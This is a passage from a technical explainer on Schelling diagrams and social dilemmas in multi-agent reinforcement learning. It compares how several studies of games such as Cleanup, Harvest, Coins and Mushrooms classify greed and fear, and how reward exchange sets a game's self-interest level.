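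The group's total is k × C(k − 1) + (5 − k) × D(k).

| Cooperators (k) | Group total | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | yes |
| 1 | 34 | no |
| 2 | 48 | no |
| 3 | 79 | yes |
| 4 | 94 | no |
| 5 | 90 | no |

Two mixes are stable: all defectors, and three cooperators with the rest defecting. With three cooperators, a cooperator who switches to defecting lowers its payoff from 13 to 12, and a defector who switches to cooperating lowers its payoff from 20 to 17. A group that starts with four cooperators will tend to settle at three, and a group that starts with one will tend to end with none. A group with two can go either way, because a cooperator would raise its payoff from 6 to 8 by defecting and a defector would raise its payoff from 12 to 13 by cooperating. A designer who looked only at the ends of the diagram would see a Prisoner's Dilemma and expect everyone to defect.

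The group does best with four cooperators, but one of them can gain 3 points by defecting. Many diagrams include a third line for the group's average return. In Hughes and colleagues' diagrams, this line shows the average if the extra agent defects. In this example, its right end would be 94/5 = 18.8, the average with four cooperators, and the line would not include the average of 18 with five.

### Taking abilities away

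The first step, obtaining the policies, is the hardest because what the diagram measures depends on them. Hughes and colleagues obtained theirs by changing what some agents could do. In Cleanup, they removed the cleaning beam from the defectors, which could then only free-ride, and gave the other agents a small reward for the group's success to encourage them to clean. In Harvest, they prevented the cooperators from gathering apples where few remained. They conclude that the diagrams prove both games are social dilemmas.

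With this method, an agent without a cleaning beam is certainly a free-rider, but an agent with one may still leave the cleaning to others. Suppose all five agents have beams, but two clean and earn 100 each while three stay in the orchard and earn 500 each. The diagram would show an average return from cooperating of 340, far more than either cleaner earned. Counting how much each agent cleaned would reveal the problem. Hughes and colleagues also don't report how many episodes or training runs the diagrams average over, so "prove" is too strong a word when the gap between the curves is small.

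### Taggers and non-taggers

Perolat and colleagues classed each of their twelve agents as a tagger or a non-tagger, depending on whether it used the time-out beam. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mix, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve to tag. But the group earned most with only five taggers. Some tagging helps the group, which fits the earlier finding that tagging protects the apples by keeping some agents out of the orchard.

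The diagram looked different earlier in training. After 500 episodes, replacing one more tagger with a non-tagger lowered the returns of every other agent. After 3,000 episodes, when there were more than five non-taggers, the same replacement helped the remaining taggers and hurt the non-taggers, probably because the taggers had one fewer opponent that could shoot back and the non-taggers had one more competitor for the apples. The rules were the same in both diagrams, so a diagram describes a game as played by agents of a certain skill.

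It is less clear that non-taggers should count as cooperators. An agent that never tags may still strip every patch it finds, so this diagram measures the conflict over tagging, not the separate conflict over eating too fast. The result also doesn't establish a dilemma in the formal sense, which requires twelve non-taggers to earn more than twelve taggers. The best mix could have seven non-taggers even if that requirement were not met.

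Perolat and colleagues also drew diagrams comparing fast and slow agents, agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, and agents with larger and smaller neural networks. The procedure works for any two kinds of policy, so a gap between the curves is not by itself evidence of a dilemma. If agents with larger networks always earn more, they may just be better at finding apples.

### Common reward and individual reward

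In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues used agents trained on a common reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual reward as defectors, then averaged the returns over 30 episodes. They found mainly greed in Cleanup, Coop Mining and the Prisoner's Dilemma arena. They found fear in Coins, Gift Refinements, all three Harvest maps and Mushrooms, a game in which some mushrooms reward only the agents that didn't eat them. They write that in these six games, an agent did better by cooperating when all the others cooperated.

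Training agents on a common reward doesn't require the designer to decide in advance what cooperation looks like, which is useful in an unfamiliar game. But agents trained this way may not learn to cooperate fully. In Cleanup, groups trained on a common reward scored 970, while groups trained with a moderate amount of reward exchange scored 1,780. A diagram built from the common-reward agents therefore shows little more than half of what full cooperation can earn.

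The result for Coins, that a player does better by cooperating with a cooperator, is hard to accept. In a two-player game, it means that R is higher than T, but Lerer and Peysakhovich measured an R of 68 and a T of 109. Guo and colleagues' own training results also point to greed. Their common-reward agents collected about 164 coins, all of their own colours. Their selfish agents collected about 101 coins of their own colours and scored 39. Each coin taken from a partner lowers the pair's total by 1, so if both figures describe the same agents, they also took about 62 of each other's coins. That makes 163 in all, so the selfish agents were just as good at collecting. Paired with a cooperator, a selfish agent would have its own colour to itself and could also take some of its partner's coins, so it should earn more than a cooperator would in its place.

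### Language models and hidden rules

*OpenSocialJax* obtains its two types by instruction. Guo and colleagues designed its versions of Cleanup and Harvest to test whether language models can work out unfamiliar rules while dealing with other agents, so some of the rules are hidden and change between episodes.

In the cleaning game, waste comes in five colours and three shades. Agents have to turn dark waste into medium, medium into light, and light into clean water, and each step needs the right tool. An agent makes a tool by visiting two stations, and the order matters. There are four kinds of station and an agent may use the same kind twice, which gives 16 ordered pairs. Seven pairs make a working tool and the other nine do nothing. Five of the tools each clear light waste of one colour, one lightens medium waste, and one lightens dark waste. The seven tools can be assigned to the 16 pairs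 in 57,657,600 ways.

In the harvesting game, each of five apple colours has its own hidden orders of rewards and regrowth speeds over the three stages of ripeness. That makes 6 × 6 = 36 possibilities per colour and 36⁵ = 60,466,176 for all five. The map also varies between episodes, but each episode keeps one map and one set of rules for five rounds of up to 400 steps.

The instructions to the models explain the social side of both games, stating that cleaning the river helps everyone and that a patch eaten bare never grows back. The agents therefore had to discover which tools work and which apples give rewards, but not why cooperation helps the group.

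Guo and colleagues tested eight models, each in teams of five copies. In the first round of the cleaning game, most teams spent between a fifth and a third of their steps testing tools. Teams started much faster in later rounds. Those made up of Claude Opus 5.5 ate their first apple at step 157 in the first round and at about step 47 after that.

Guo and colleagues tracked how cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents using the effective number of cleaners, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the work. If two agents each do half the cleaning, the result is 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2. A falling number can mean either a sensible division of labour or free-riding, so they also counted the total waste cleared. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept their cleaning and scores high, which suggests a division of labour. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash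 cleaned less and earned less in later rounds, which suggests free-riding. In the second round of one GPT-6-Luna game, one agent ate 39 apples without going near the river, while another cleared 49 tiles of waste and ate nothing.

For the Schelling diagrams, GPT-6-Luna played all five agents. Cooperators were instructed to value the group's total score above their own, and defectors to care only about their own. The agents didn't know each other's roles. The diagrams showed greed without fear in the cleaning game, and both motives in the harvesting game.

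These roles set an agent's goal but not its actions, so the defectors, who were told to eat as many apples as they could, were free to clean. In the cleaning game, a lone cooperator earned more than an agent did when all five were defectors, so any one of those five could have raised its own score by behaving like the lone cooperator. The absence of fear therefore partly reflects how well GPT-6-Luna pursues its own interest. If the five defectors had understood that one of them should clean, D(0) would have been higher and the gap smaller.

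Each mix was tested on three configurations, which makes 18 episodes per game. The number of configurations tested matters more than their share of the total, which is extremely small because there are tens of millions. If three randomly drawn configurations were all dilemmas, then at 95 per cent confidence up to 63 per cent of all configurations might still not be. Bringing that limit below 5 per cent would take 59 random draws without an exception, whether there were a thousand configurations or a billion.

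The gap in coverage probably matters more for the harvesting game. Most of the 57 million rule sets in the cleaning game only change which stations an agent must visit and therefore how far it walks. In the harvesting game, the hidden rules change the incentives directly. If apples of some colour give the most reward when unripe, nobody gains by waiting for them to ripen. If the most rewarding stage is also the one after which apples regrow most slowly, the conflict is sharper. Three configurations can include at most 15 of the 36 possible rules for a colour.

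### Two verdicts on Harvest

Researchers have measured Harvest with every method except human play, and their verdicts differ.

| Cooperators | Defectors | Agents | Does defecting pay if all the others cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not tag | tag | 12 | yes |
| cannot tag or gather sparse apples | unrestricted | 10, of two types | yes, for both types |
| trained on common reward | trained on individual reward | 7 | no |
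| told to value the group's total | told to value their own score | 5 | yes |

The third row comes from *SocialJax*, which finds only fear. The fourth comes from *OpenSocialJax*, where defecting was better in every mix of cooperators and defectors. The first row concerns a different kind of defection, as explained above.

The maps can explain part of the disagreement. On the Open map of *SocialJax*, seven common-reward agents scored 420 in total and seven selfish ones scored 67. Each cooperator's share was therefore 60, about 90 per cent of the selfish group's total. An agent that defects from a cooperative group and strips the map would have to collect almost as much as seven selfish agents together before it came out ahead. On the Closed and Partnership maps, a cooperator's share is around 70 per cent of the selfish group's total. Defecting against cooperators may well not increase an agent's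 score on these maps.

The language models earned much less by cooperating. The Claude Opus 5.5 teams, the best in the harvesting game, earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.9 for GPT-6-Luna. A share of 13.5 points is about 30 per cent of what a whole GPT-6-Luna team earned (44.5), so a defector needs far less to beat it. A round also lasted at most 400 steps, which leaves less time for spared apples to multiply, and an apple left to ripen may go to a rival. These totals come from teams without assigned roles, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the payoffs in the diagrams.

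The choice of defectors can explain the rest. The selfish agents in *SocialJax* had learned to defect crudely, destroying their own food supply and leaving about one apple on the whole Open map. A more skilful defector would eat somewhat faster than its companions but spare the last three apples in each patch, and might well earn more than a cooperator. The diagram would then show greed on the same map. GPT-6-Luna's instructions included the fact that apples never regrow in a bare patch, so its defectors could hold back when that benefited them.

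Cooperators in *SocialJax* generally became more hesitant to harvest when a defector was present, which lowered their own returns and strengthened the fear incentive to defect.

A designer can find out which explanation is right by changing one thing at a time. Adding the more careful defector to the *SocialJax* map would test the effect of the policies, and shortening its episodes to 400 steps would test the effect of episode length.

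### People at the river

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues had 120 people play Cleanup in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which everyone had a distinct colour and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned, and seven anonymous episodes in which the other players looked alike and each player could see only their own cleaning. Half of the groups started with the anonymous episodes. An episode took about two minutes, and players received half a penny per point on top of a fixed £15.

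People cleaned more when others could identify them (F(1, 310) = 199.4, p < 0.0001), and their groups earned more (F(1, 310) = 89.4, p < 0.0001). They also took turns more (F(1, 311) = 29.4, p < 0.0001) and divided the river into territories less (F(1, 310) = 138.4, p < 0.0001). Groups that took turns more also tended to earn more (p = 0.001). An F value compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them, so a large one is unlikely to arise by chance. The second number in each bracket is close to the 336 episodes played, so the tests treated episodes from the same group as largely independent. A stricter test would compare one average per group in each condition, but effects this large would probably still appear.

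These tests show that being identifiable changes how people behave, but not that the game is a dilemma, because both versions had the same payoffs. To test for a dilemma, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the results of play. One relates a player's earnings to how far that player's cleaning was above or below the group average, and the other relates the group's earnings to its average cleaning. In a dilemma, they expect the first line to slope down and the second to slope up. They say their analyses verify that the game has the structure of a social dilemma.

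The idea comes from the standard public goods experiment. Four players each have 20 tokens and decide how many to put in a pool, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. Each token in the pool returns 0.4 to the player who gave it and 1.6 to the group as a whole, so giving raises the group's total but lowers the giver's own payoff. On a Schelling diagram, the lines for giving and for keeping both slope upward, because each player earns more when more of the others give.

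But they would also do so in a game with no dilemma. If the experimenter multiplies the pool by 5, each token returns 1.25 to its giver, and even a selfish player should give everything. Within any group, though, those who give less still earn more, because all four receive the same share of the pool. The first line has a slope of −1 in both games. The printed definition of fear and greed has the same fault, because comparing members of the same group doesn't show what a player would earn by switching.

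Skill can distort the first line in the other direction, because a practised player may both clean more and eat more, which hides what the player gives up by cleaning. An experimenter could avoid both problems by asking randomly chosen players to stay out of the river for an episode and comparing their earnings with those of players in similar groups who were not asked.

### Players with unequal payoffs

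A single pair of curves is enough only if the agents are interchangeable. *Fairness over Equality* introduces versions of Coins and Harvest where they are not, and plots separate curves for each type of agent. In one version of Coins, a low-reward agent earns 0.5 per coin and a high-reward agent earns 1.5. When its partner takes one of its coins, the low-reward agent loses 1 and the high-reward agent loses 3.

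Suppose 40 coins of each colour appear, the players collect them all, and a defector reaches half of a cooperator's coins. The payoffs are then:

| | R | P | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-reward agent | 20 | 0 | −10 | 30 |
| High-reward agent | 60 | 0 | −30 | 90 |

Each agent faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the high-reward agent's payoffs are three times the low-reward agent's. If a designer drew one pair of curves for both agents, and most cooperators happened to be high-reward and most defectors low-reward, cooperating with a cooperator would seem to earn about 60 and defecting against one about 30. The diagram would show no greed, although both agents have it.

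The pair's total falls from 80 to 0 if only the low-reward agent defects, but stays at 80 if only the high-reward agent defects, because that agent gains as much as its partner loses. This difference matters to a designer who cares about the group's total, but the game qualifies as a dilemma anyway because *Fairness over Equality* checks the conditions for each agent separately.

The paper also uses a second version of Coins, in which only one agent's coins appear for 25 steps after that agent takes a coin of its partner's colour. In Harvest, five of the ten agents either earn more per apple than the other five or have a wider beam. To obtain cooperators, the researchers prevented agents from taking their partner's coins in Coins, and from tagging and gathering apples in sparse areas in Harvest. They averaged over five experiments of ten episodes each.

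Defecting gave both types a higher return in all four versions. In the second version of Coins, the type with the higher return changed as cooperation increased, which a single pair of curves would not have shown.

In Harvest, even separate curves don't show how many of the cooperating companions belong to each type. An agent has four companions of its own type and five of the other, which gives 5 × 6 = 30 possible combinations of cooperators, but the horizontal axis has only ten positions, from 0 to 9. Four cooperators with wide beams, which they may not use, might affect the group quite differently from four ordinary ones. If the differences are large, a table of all 30 combinations is safer than a curve.

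### Policies outside the diagram

The equilibria in a Schelling diagram assume that players choose only from two sets of policies, cooperating and defecting. If a policy outside both sets earns more than either, the group with three cooperators in the five-player example isn't stable in the full game. Conditional cooperators can make full cooperation stable even when the diagram shows strong greed.

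A designer can check whether the diagram leaves out an important policy by fixing the policies of four agents and training a new selfish agent as the fifth. If the new agent's return rises well above both curves, a policy is missing. The four fixed agents can include anywhere from zero to four cooperators, so the check takes five training runs, or several times as many if the designer repeats each with different partners. If the new agent does no better than the curves, that is only weak evidence that the diagram is complete, because the agent may have failed to find the best response.

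Sampling error limits what the designer can conclude from a small gap between the curves. If returns in the five-player example have a standard deviation of 10 points between episodes and each average comes from 30 episodes, the standard error of a difference between the curves is about 2.6 points. That is small enough to detect the 8 points of greed, but not the 3 points of fear or the single point by which cooperating beats defecting when two others cooperate. Without that single point, the equilibrium at three cooperators disappears. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 800 episodes for each average.

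Four cooperators in the same episode don't count as four independent observations, because they share the same apples and the same random events. When training runs vary a lot, five separately trained sets of agents with 30 episodes each are more informative than one set with 150. For the same reason, in tests with language models and hidden rules, new configurations are more informative than more rounds on the old ones.

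## Telling a dilemma from a failure to learn

A group of selfish agents may strip an orchard or leave a river dirty because defecting earns each agent more, as in a social dilemma. They may also do it because training failed to find a policy that would have earned each of them more, in which case their interests never conflicted. A Schelling diagram can't always separate these explanations, because its defectors often come from the same training. If that training went badly, the diagram compares cooperators with agents that had learned poorly.

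Agents can fail to learn a better policy even on a board of 25 squares. Yasir and colleagues' Stag Hunt agents settled for plants although hunting together earned far more reward. A designer can check for such a failure by making agents share their rewards. If selfishness caused the poor result, the group should do better once each agent receives enough of the others' rewards. If the agents lacked skill, sharing might make no difference. However, sharing can also make a good policy easier to find, so the designer needs a second check if the group improves.

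### Reward exchange and the self-interest level

In reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then trains on

s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ rⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other agents. If s is 1, this is individual reward. If s is 1/n, every agent receives the group's average, which amounts to a common reward.

For payoff tables, Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep and still each earn more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the others do. The next table shows one player's payoffs after the exchange, for a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4.

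| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 | 0s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 4s |
| Defect | 4s + 0(1 − s) = 4s | 1s + 1(1 − s) = 1 |

Cooperating earns more in the first column if 3 > 4s and in the second if 4 − 4s > 1. Both hold when s is below 3/4, so that is the self-interest level. A player that keeps 70 per cent of its reward earns 3 by cooperating with a cooperator and 2.8 by defecting, but if it keeps 80 per cent, defecting earns 3.2. The level is 2/3 for both Chicken, where the exchange has to remove greed, and the Stag Hunt, where it has to remove fear.

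The level also depends on the size of the group. Suppose a cooperator gives up 1 point and adds 3 points to the others' total, split equally among them. With two players, this is the Prisoner's Dilemma above. With three, the level falls to 3/5, and with n players it is 3/(n + 2), which is 1/3 for a group of seven. In each case, an agent has to value another agent's point at a third of its own. This weight, (1 − s)/((n − 1)s), is a better measure than s for comparing games with different numbers of players.

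Equal sharing can exaggerate the conflict in games where agents affect only some of the others. In a ring of three where each cooperator's 3 points go to the next player, agents that share equally can still keep only 3/5 of their reward. They can keep 3/4 if each gives the remaining quarter to the player whose cooperation benefits it. The rooms in Collect have this structure because each agent can help only one other.

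An older measure, from Apt and Schäfer's *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011), has a weaker requirement. It is the smallest fraction of the group's total reward that each player would have to receive, on top of their own reward, to make the group's best outcome a pure Nash equilibrium. In an n-player Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own reward by c and raises every other player's by b, the fraction is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With c = 1, b = 3 and two players, it is one half, which gives the other player's reward the same relative weight as when each player keeps 3/4 of their own reward and gives the rest to the other. The two measures differ on the Stag Hunt, where the selfishness level is 0 because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues' stricter requirement suits learning agents better, because agents that start out defecting may never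 leave the bad equilibrium.

### Estimating the level by training

Nobody can calculate the level of a large grid world from its rules, so Willis and colleagues estimated it for three Melting Pot games in their 2025 work on Markov games. Seven agents played Commons Harvest and Cleanup, and five played Externality Mushrooms, in episodes of 2,000 steps. Each agent had its own network and learned with PPO.

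Training followed a curriculum, a sequence of gradually harder tasks:

1. One agent learned the game alone. The researchers then added agents one at a time until the group was complete, with each agent training on its own reward.
2. The agents continued training while the researchers lowered s in nine steps, from a setting where an agent's own reward counted 20 times as much as another's to a common reward.
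3. The estimate was the largest s at which the group's return was not significantly below the best return at any s.

In the first stage, agents learn the skills they need and then develop selfish habits. If these agents later start to cooperate at a given s, their cooperation probably doesn't depend on a lucky start. The researchers repeated the whole sequence with five random seeds.

Cleanup needed extra preparation because waste in the standard game arrives faster than one agent can remove it. Willis and colleagues multiplied the growth of waste and apples by n/7, where n is the number of agents. They also trained their first agent in a version that capped waste at 40 per cent, so that any cleaning made some apples grow.

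In Commons Harvest, one agent alone earned more than any larger group did. Groups of two to four still kept the orchard productive in all five runs, but with five or more agents the returns collapsed. These agents had already learned to harvest sustainably in smaller groups, so ignorance of regrowth is unlikely to explain the collapse. In the second stage, the same seven agents recovered once they shared enough reward, which suggests that seven was not too many for the orchard.

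The table gives the group's average return near the estimated levels. The second column is the weight an agent puts on another's reward relative to its own.

| Share kept (s) | Relative weight | Commons Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.2 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | – | 4,313 |

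Willis and colleagues place the level of Commons Harvest between 0.29 and 0.33, and that of Cleanup between 0.25 and 0.29. This difference depends on their use of a significance threshold of 0.1. In Cleanup, the return was lower at 0.29 than at 0.25 with a p-value of 0.06, so with the usual threshold of 0.05, both games would have the same estimate.

Recordings show how the exchange changed behaviour in Cleanup. After the first stage, three agents cleaned at the start of an episode, left for the orchard when apples appeared, and returned only when apples stopped growing. After the second stage, one of the three cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and received only its share of the others' rewards.

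Agents at a low s had also trained for longer than agents at a high s, so extra practice might explain part of the improvement. To check this, the researchers put agents that had only played alone straight into full groups. Groups with individual reward never became cooperative, but groups at the estimated self-interest level did. Groups that kept slightly more of their own reward also became cooperative, but more slowly. The estimate is therefore the share at which even agents with selfish habits start to cooperate, and agents without those habits can learn to cooperate while keeping more.

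Finally, the researchers drew Schelling diagrams from 225 episodes of each mix of cooperators and defectors. Commons Harvest and Cleanup met the researchers' conditions for a social dilemma, but Externality Mushrooms did not. In Commons Harvest, defecting earned an agent more in every mix, and each additional cooperator raised the group's total.

### Mushrooms

In Mushrooms, agents earn rewards by eating mushrooms of different colours. Red gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. Green gives 2 points, split equally among all five agents, so the eater gets 0.4. Blue gives 3 points, split among the four other agents. After eating green or blue, an agent can't move while it digests. Orange mushrooms serve mainly as a punishment, because eating one destroys some of the red ones.

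The game looks like a social dilemma in which red is the selfish choice. Eating a mushroom gives an immediate reward, as *Melting Pot 2.0* notes, but it also determines, more slowly, which mushrooms grow next. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains this growth rule in terms of spores, each of which may become a new mushroom.

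| Mushroom eaten | New red | New green | New blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0.75 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 0 |
| Blue | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A group that eats only red mushrooms replaces just three-quarters of what it eats and eventually runs out. Green mushrooms more than replace themselves. Suppose an agent chooses between a red mushroom and a green one, and somebody eats every green mushroom that grows later. Both choices produce the same number of new red mushrooms at first, so the agent can compare the 1 point it gets for red with the points it gets from the green mushroom and its descendants. The first green mushroom gives it 0.4 points, the next generation gives 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the one after that gives 0.576. These already add up to 1.456 points, so a purely selfish agent should choose green.

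Willis and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their trained agents. Agents that had gone through the first stage of the curriculum were more inclined to eat green mushrooms than agents trained in a full group from the start, which ate almost only red ones. Both kinds had trained only on their own rewards. In the Schelling diagram, an agent generally earned more by playing like the curriculum agents. Without the curriculum, PPO had failed to learn this because the benefit came many steps later, when other agents ate the additional green mushrooms.

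The curriculum helped because the reward for a green mushroom depends on the size of the group. An agent playing alone gets all 2 points, twice the reward for red. With two agents, each gets 1 point, and red gives a higher immediate reward only when there are three or more. Agents therefore learned to eat green when the benefit was obvious and kept doing so as the group grew. Habit could explain some of this, but the diagram shows that continuing to eat green also benefited the agents.

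Willis and colleagues formally reject the game because their definition requires every switch to cooperation to raise the group's total return, and the total was highest with one defector. This reason is weak on its own, since Too Many Cooks in Prison has the same feature and still contains a conflict. The better reason is that individuals usually got a higher return by cooperating. Sharing rewards also slightly lowered the group's return, as one would expect if there was no conflict to remove.

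### The same game in SocialJax

Guo and colleagues nevertheless class their own version of Mushrooms as a social dilemma with fear. Both the rules and the agents differ:

| | Willis and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Digestion of red, green and blue | 0, 5 and 10 steps in *Melting Pot 2.0* | 10, 15 and 20 steps |
| Eating an orange mushroom | eater loses 0.1, some red ones disappear | every agent loses 0.2 |
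| Source of the cooperators | individual reward with a curriculum | common reward |
| Source of the defectors | individual reward without a curriculum | individual reward |
| Effect of sharing rewards | slightly lower return | much higher return |

The digestion times probably don't explain the disagreement. In both versions, green takes five steps longer than red, and blue takes ten longer. Madhushani and colleagues, who used the Melting Pot game unmodified, give 0, 10 and 15 steps, which would make green less attractive there than in *SocialJax*.

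A difference in the cooperators is a more likely explanation. Agents trained on a common reward ate about 20 blue mushrooms per episode, compared with about 4 for selfish agents. An agent gets nothing from the blue mushrooms it eats, so a blue-eater among red-eaters gives a lot away and receives little. Willis and colleagues' cooperators had trained on their own rewards and had no immediate reason to eat blue. So one diagram may show that an agent among defectors does not benefit from eating blue, while the other may show that it benefits from eating green.

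Guo and colleagues also list the game as an example of Chicken. Madhushani and colleagues do too, and argue that a selfish agent should eat red when the others eat green or blue, and green when the others eat red. But Guo and colleagues' diagram shows the opposite pattern, in which an agent does better by cooperating when the others cooperate and defecting when they defect.

The higher return from sharing rewards does not prove that selfishness was the problem, because sharing also changes what an agent earns at the moment it eats. The next table shows this immediate reward in a group of five and the group returns that Guo and colleagues measured. The ratio in the first column is the relative weight an agent places on each other agent's reward.

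| Ratio | Share kept (s) | Red | Green | Blue | Group return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 232 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 342 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 415 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 410 |
| 1 (common) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 398 |

At ratios of 0.5 and above, green and blue mushrooms give more reward than red ones even before any new mushrooms grow. An agent that counts the time it spends digesting would switch at a slightly higher ratio. Agents no longer have to discover the delayed benefit of green mushrooms, so the return would rise even if selfish agents had only failed to learn about that benefit. Running the curriculum in this version would help to show whether the game is a dilemma or the agents failed to learn. If agents trained on their own rewards then reached a return of about 400, selfishness was not the obstacle.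 If they fell back to about 232, the dilemma would be much more credible.

### Returns at different reward ratios

Guo and colleagues repeated the test in all nine of their environments. The last column gives the smallest ratio that reached at least 95 per cent of the best return.

| Environment | 0 (individual) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (common) | Smallest sufficient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
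| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 |
| Harvest, Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 1 |
| Harvest, Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.75 |
| Harvest, Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 | 0.75 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.25 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 0.5 |
| Gift Refinements | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 1 |
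| Prisoner's Dilemma arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 | 0.5 |

Coins is a useful test of the method because its incentives are simple. If w is the ratio, taking a partner's coin is worth 1 − 2w to an agent and leaving it for the partner is worth w, so leaving it is better when w is above 1/3. As this predicts, the measured return reaches its maximum between w = 0.25 and w = 0.5. The return already rises at w = 0.25, perhaps because an agent then values its own coins more than its partner's and collects them first.

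Gift Refinements doesn't fit so well. A gift takes 1 point from the giver and brings the receiver 3, so giving should benefit the giver whenever w is above 1/3. Yet the return at w = 0.5 was only 299, compared with 505 under a common reward. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a strong incentive to free-ride. But at w = 0.5, a gift still earns the giver a net 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 points, compared with 2 under a common reward. The time needed to find a partner could cancel out this smaller gain, giving agents a real incentive to keep their tokens, or the gain might have been too small for them to learn from. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

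The results for Harvest also depend on small differences. The Open map counts as needing a common reward because the return at a ratio of 0.75 was 393, just short of the 95 per cent mark of 399. The standard deviation at that ratio was 21, so another set of runs could easily have changed the result. Willis and colleagues used their own map and a curriculum, and their estimate for Commons Harvest corresponds to a ratio of about 0.4. Both methods give 0.5 for Cleanup.

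### Why common reward is not a ceiling

Training a group on a common reward doesn't always produce the highest return the group can reach, though researchers often assume it does. In Cleanup, agents with a common reward earned 970, while agents with a ratio of 0.5 earned 1,780. The runs at 0.5 varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 340, but the gap is more than twice that. Agents that Guo and colleagues trained to favour the others' rewards over their own also earned more than 970, at about 1,410.

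A common reward removes the conflict of interest but, as in Radke and colleagues' team of six, makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped. In a group of seven, an agent's reward rises by one-seventh of a point whether it or any of the other six picks an apple. If the agents' rewards fluctuate independently and by similar amounts, the noise from the other six is √6, or about 2.4, times as large as the agent's own contribution. At a ratio of 0.5, the noise is about 1.2 times as large. An agent can also stop working and still receive its share, and it may not learn to start again because its reward drops only slightly.

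*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) found a similar effect in Cleanup by varying how much agents were rewarded for their own results, their team's and the whole group's. Agents rewarded mostly for the group's results but slightly for their own earned 33 per cent more than agents rewarded only for the group's. In Willis and colleagues' Commons Harvest, seven agents with a common reward earned less in total than one agent alone, although they could have raised the total by letting one agent harvest while the other six waited in an empty corner.

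Agents trained on a common reward may not reach the best return that cooperation can achieve. If they do no better than selfish agents, the game may still be a dilemma that neither group learned to solve, and even if they do better, the difference may understate the benefit of cooperation. It is safer to compare selfish agents with the best return from any method, including training with several reward ratios or writing a program by hand.

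The 0 for selfish agents in Cleanup is no more reliable a measure of what selfishness leads to, because those agents may never have discovered what cleaning does. Willis and colleagues' selfish agents learned to clean before they met each other, and once together they did some cleaning and ate some apples. Part of the gap between 0 and 1,780 may therefore come from agents not knowing what cleaning does, even though the temptation to free-ride is real.

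### Training against fixed partners

A more direct check is to freeze every agent except one and train that agent on its own reward, the same method a designer can use to find policies missing from a Schelling diagram. If the agent joins a group of defectors and earns more by cooperating, the defectors were not playing their best responses, and their poor result was at least partly a failure to learn. If it joins a group of cooperators and earns more by defecting, the game does give agents an incentive to exploit cooperators (greed). Freezing the others also keeps the learner's environment from changing during training.

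Madhushani and colleagues tried this in two-player token games with known payoff tables. They trained partners with attitudes ranging from slightly competitive to strongly altruistic, froze them, and then trained a selfish agent against the mixture. In the Stag Hunt, the agent tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken it tended to do the reverse, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it defected against everyone. The payoff tables predict these responses, so the method can reveal the type of game. However, the method needs varied partners. An agent trained only with selfish partners in the Stag Hunt learned to defect against everyone, because it never met a reliable cooperator.

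Madhushani and colleagues' results also show that such a learner can miss the best response. They trained agents directly on Melting Pot's test scenarios, with the scenario's own partners, and scored each agent from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result of any agent in that scenario. The directly trained agents averaged 1.000 in the Prisoner's Dilemma but 0.900 in Mushrooms, so in at least one Mushrooms scenario they scored lower than an agent that had never trained on it.

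Skilled partners can make the check slow. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that a new agent in Coins learned much more slowly against a fully trained defector than against other partners, because the defector took the coins before the new agent could reach them. Starting the learner from an already trained policy would help, and adding weaker partners might too. In Mushrooms, agents that also trained against earlier, less skilled versions of selfish partners scored 0.846, compared with 0.612 for agents that trained only against the final versions.

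Changing one agent at a time also misses improvements that need several agents. If Cleanup needs three cleaners, a single learner among free-riders has no reason to clean, but three learners trained together might discover that they all get more reward by cleaning. A designer can therefore also unfreeze two or three agents at once, though this brings back some of the instability that freezing removed.

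### Curricula, single agents and patience

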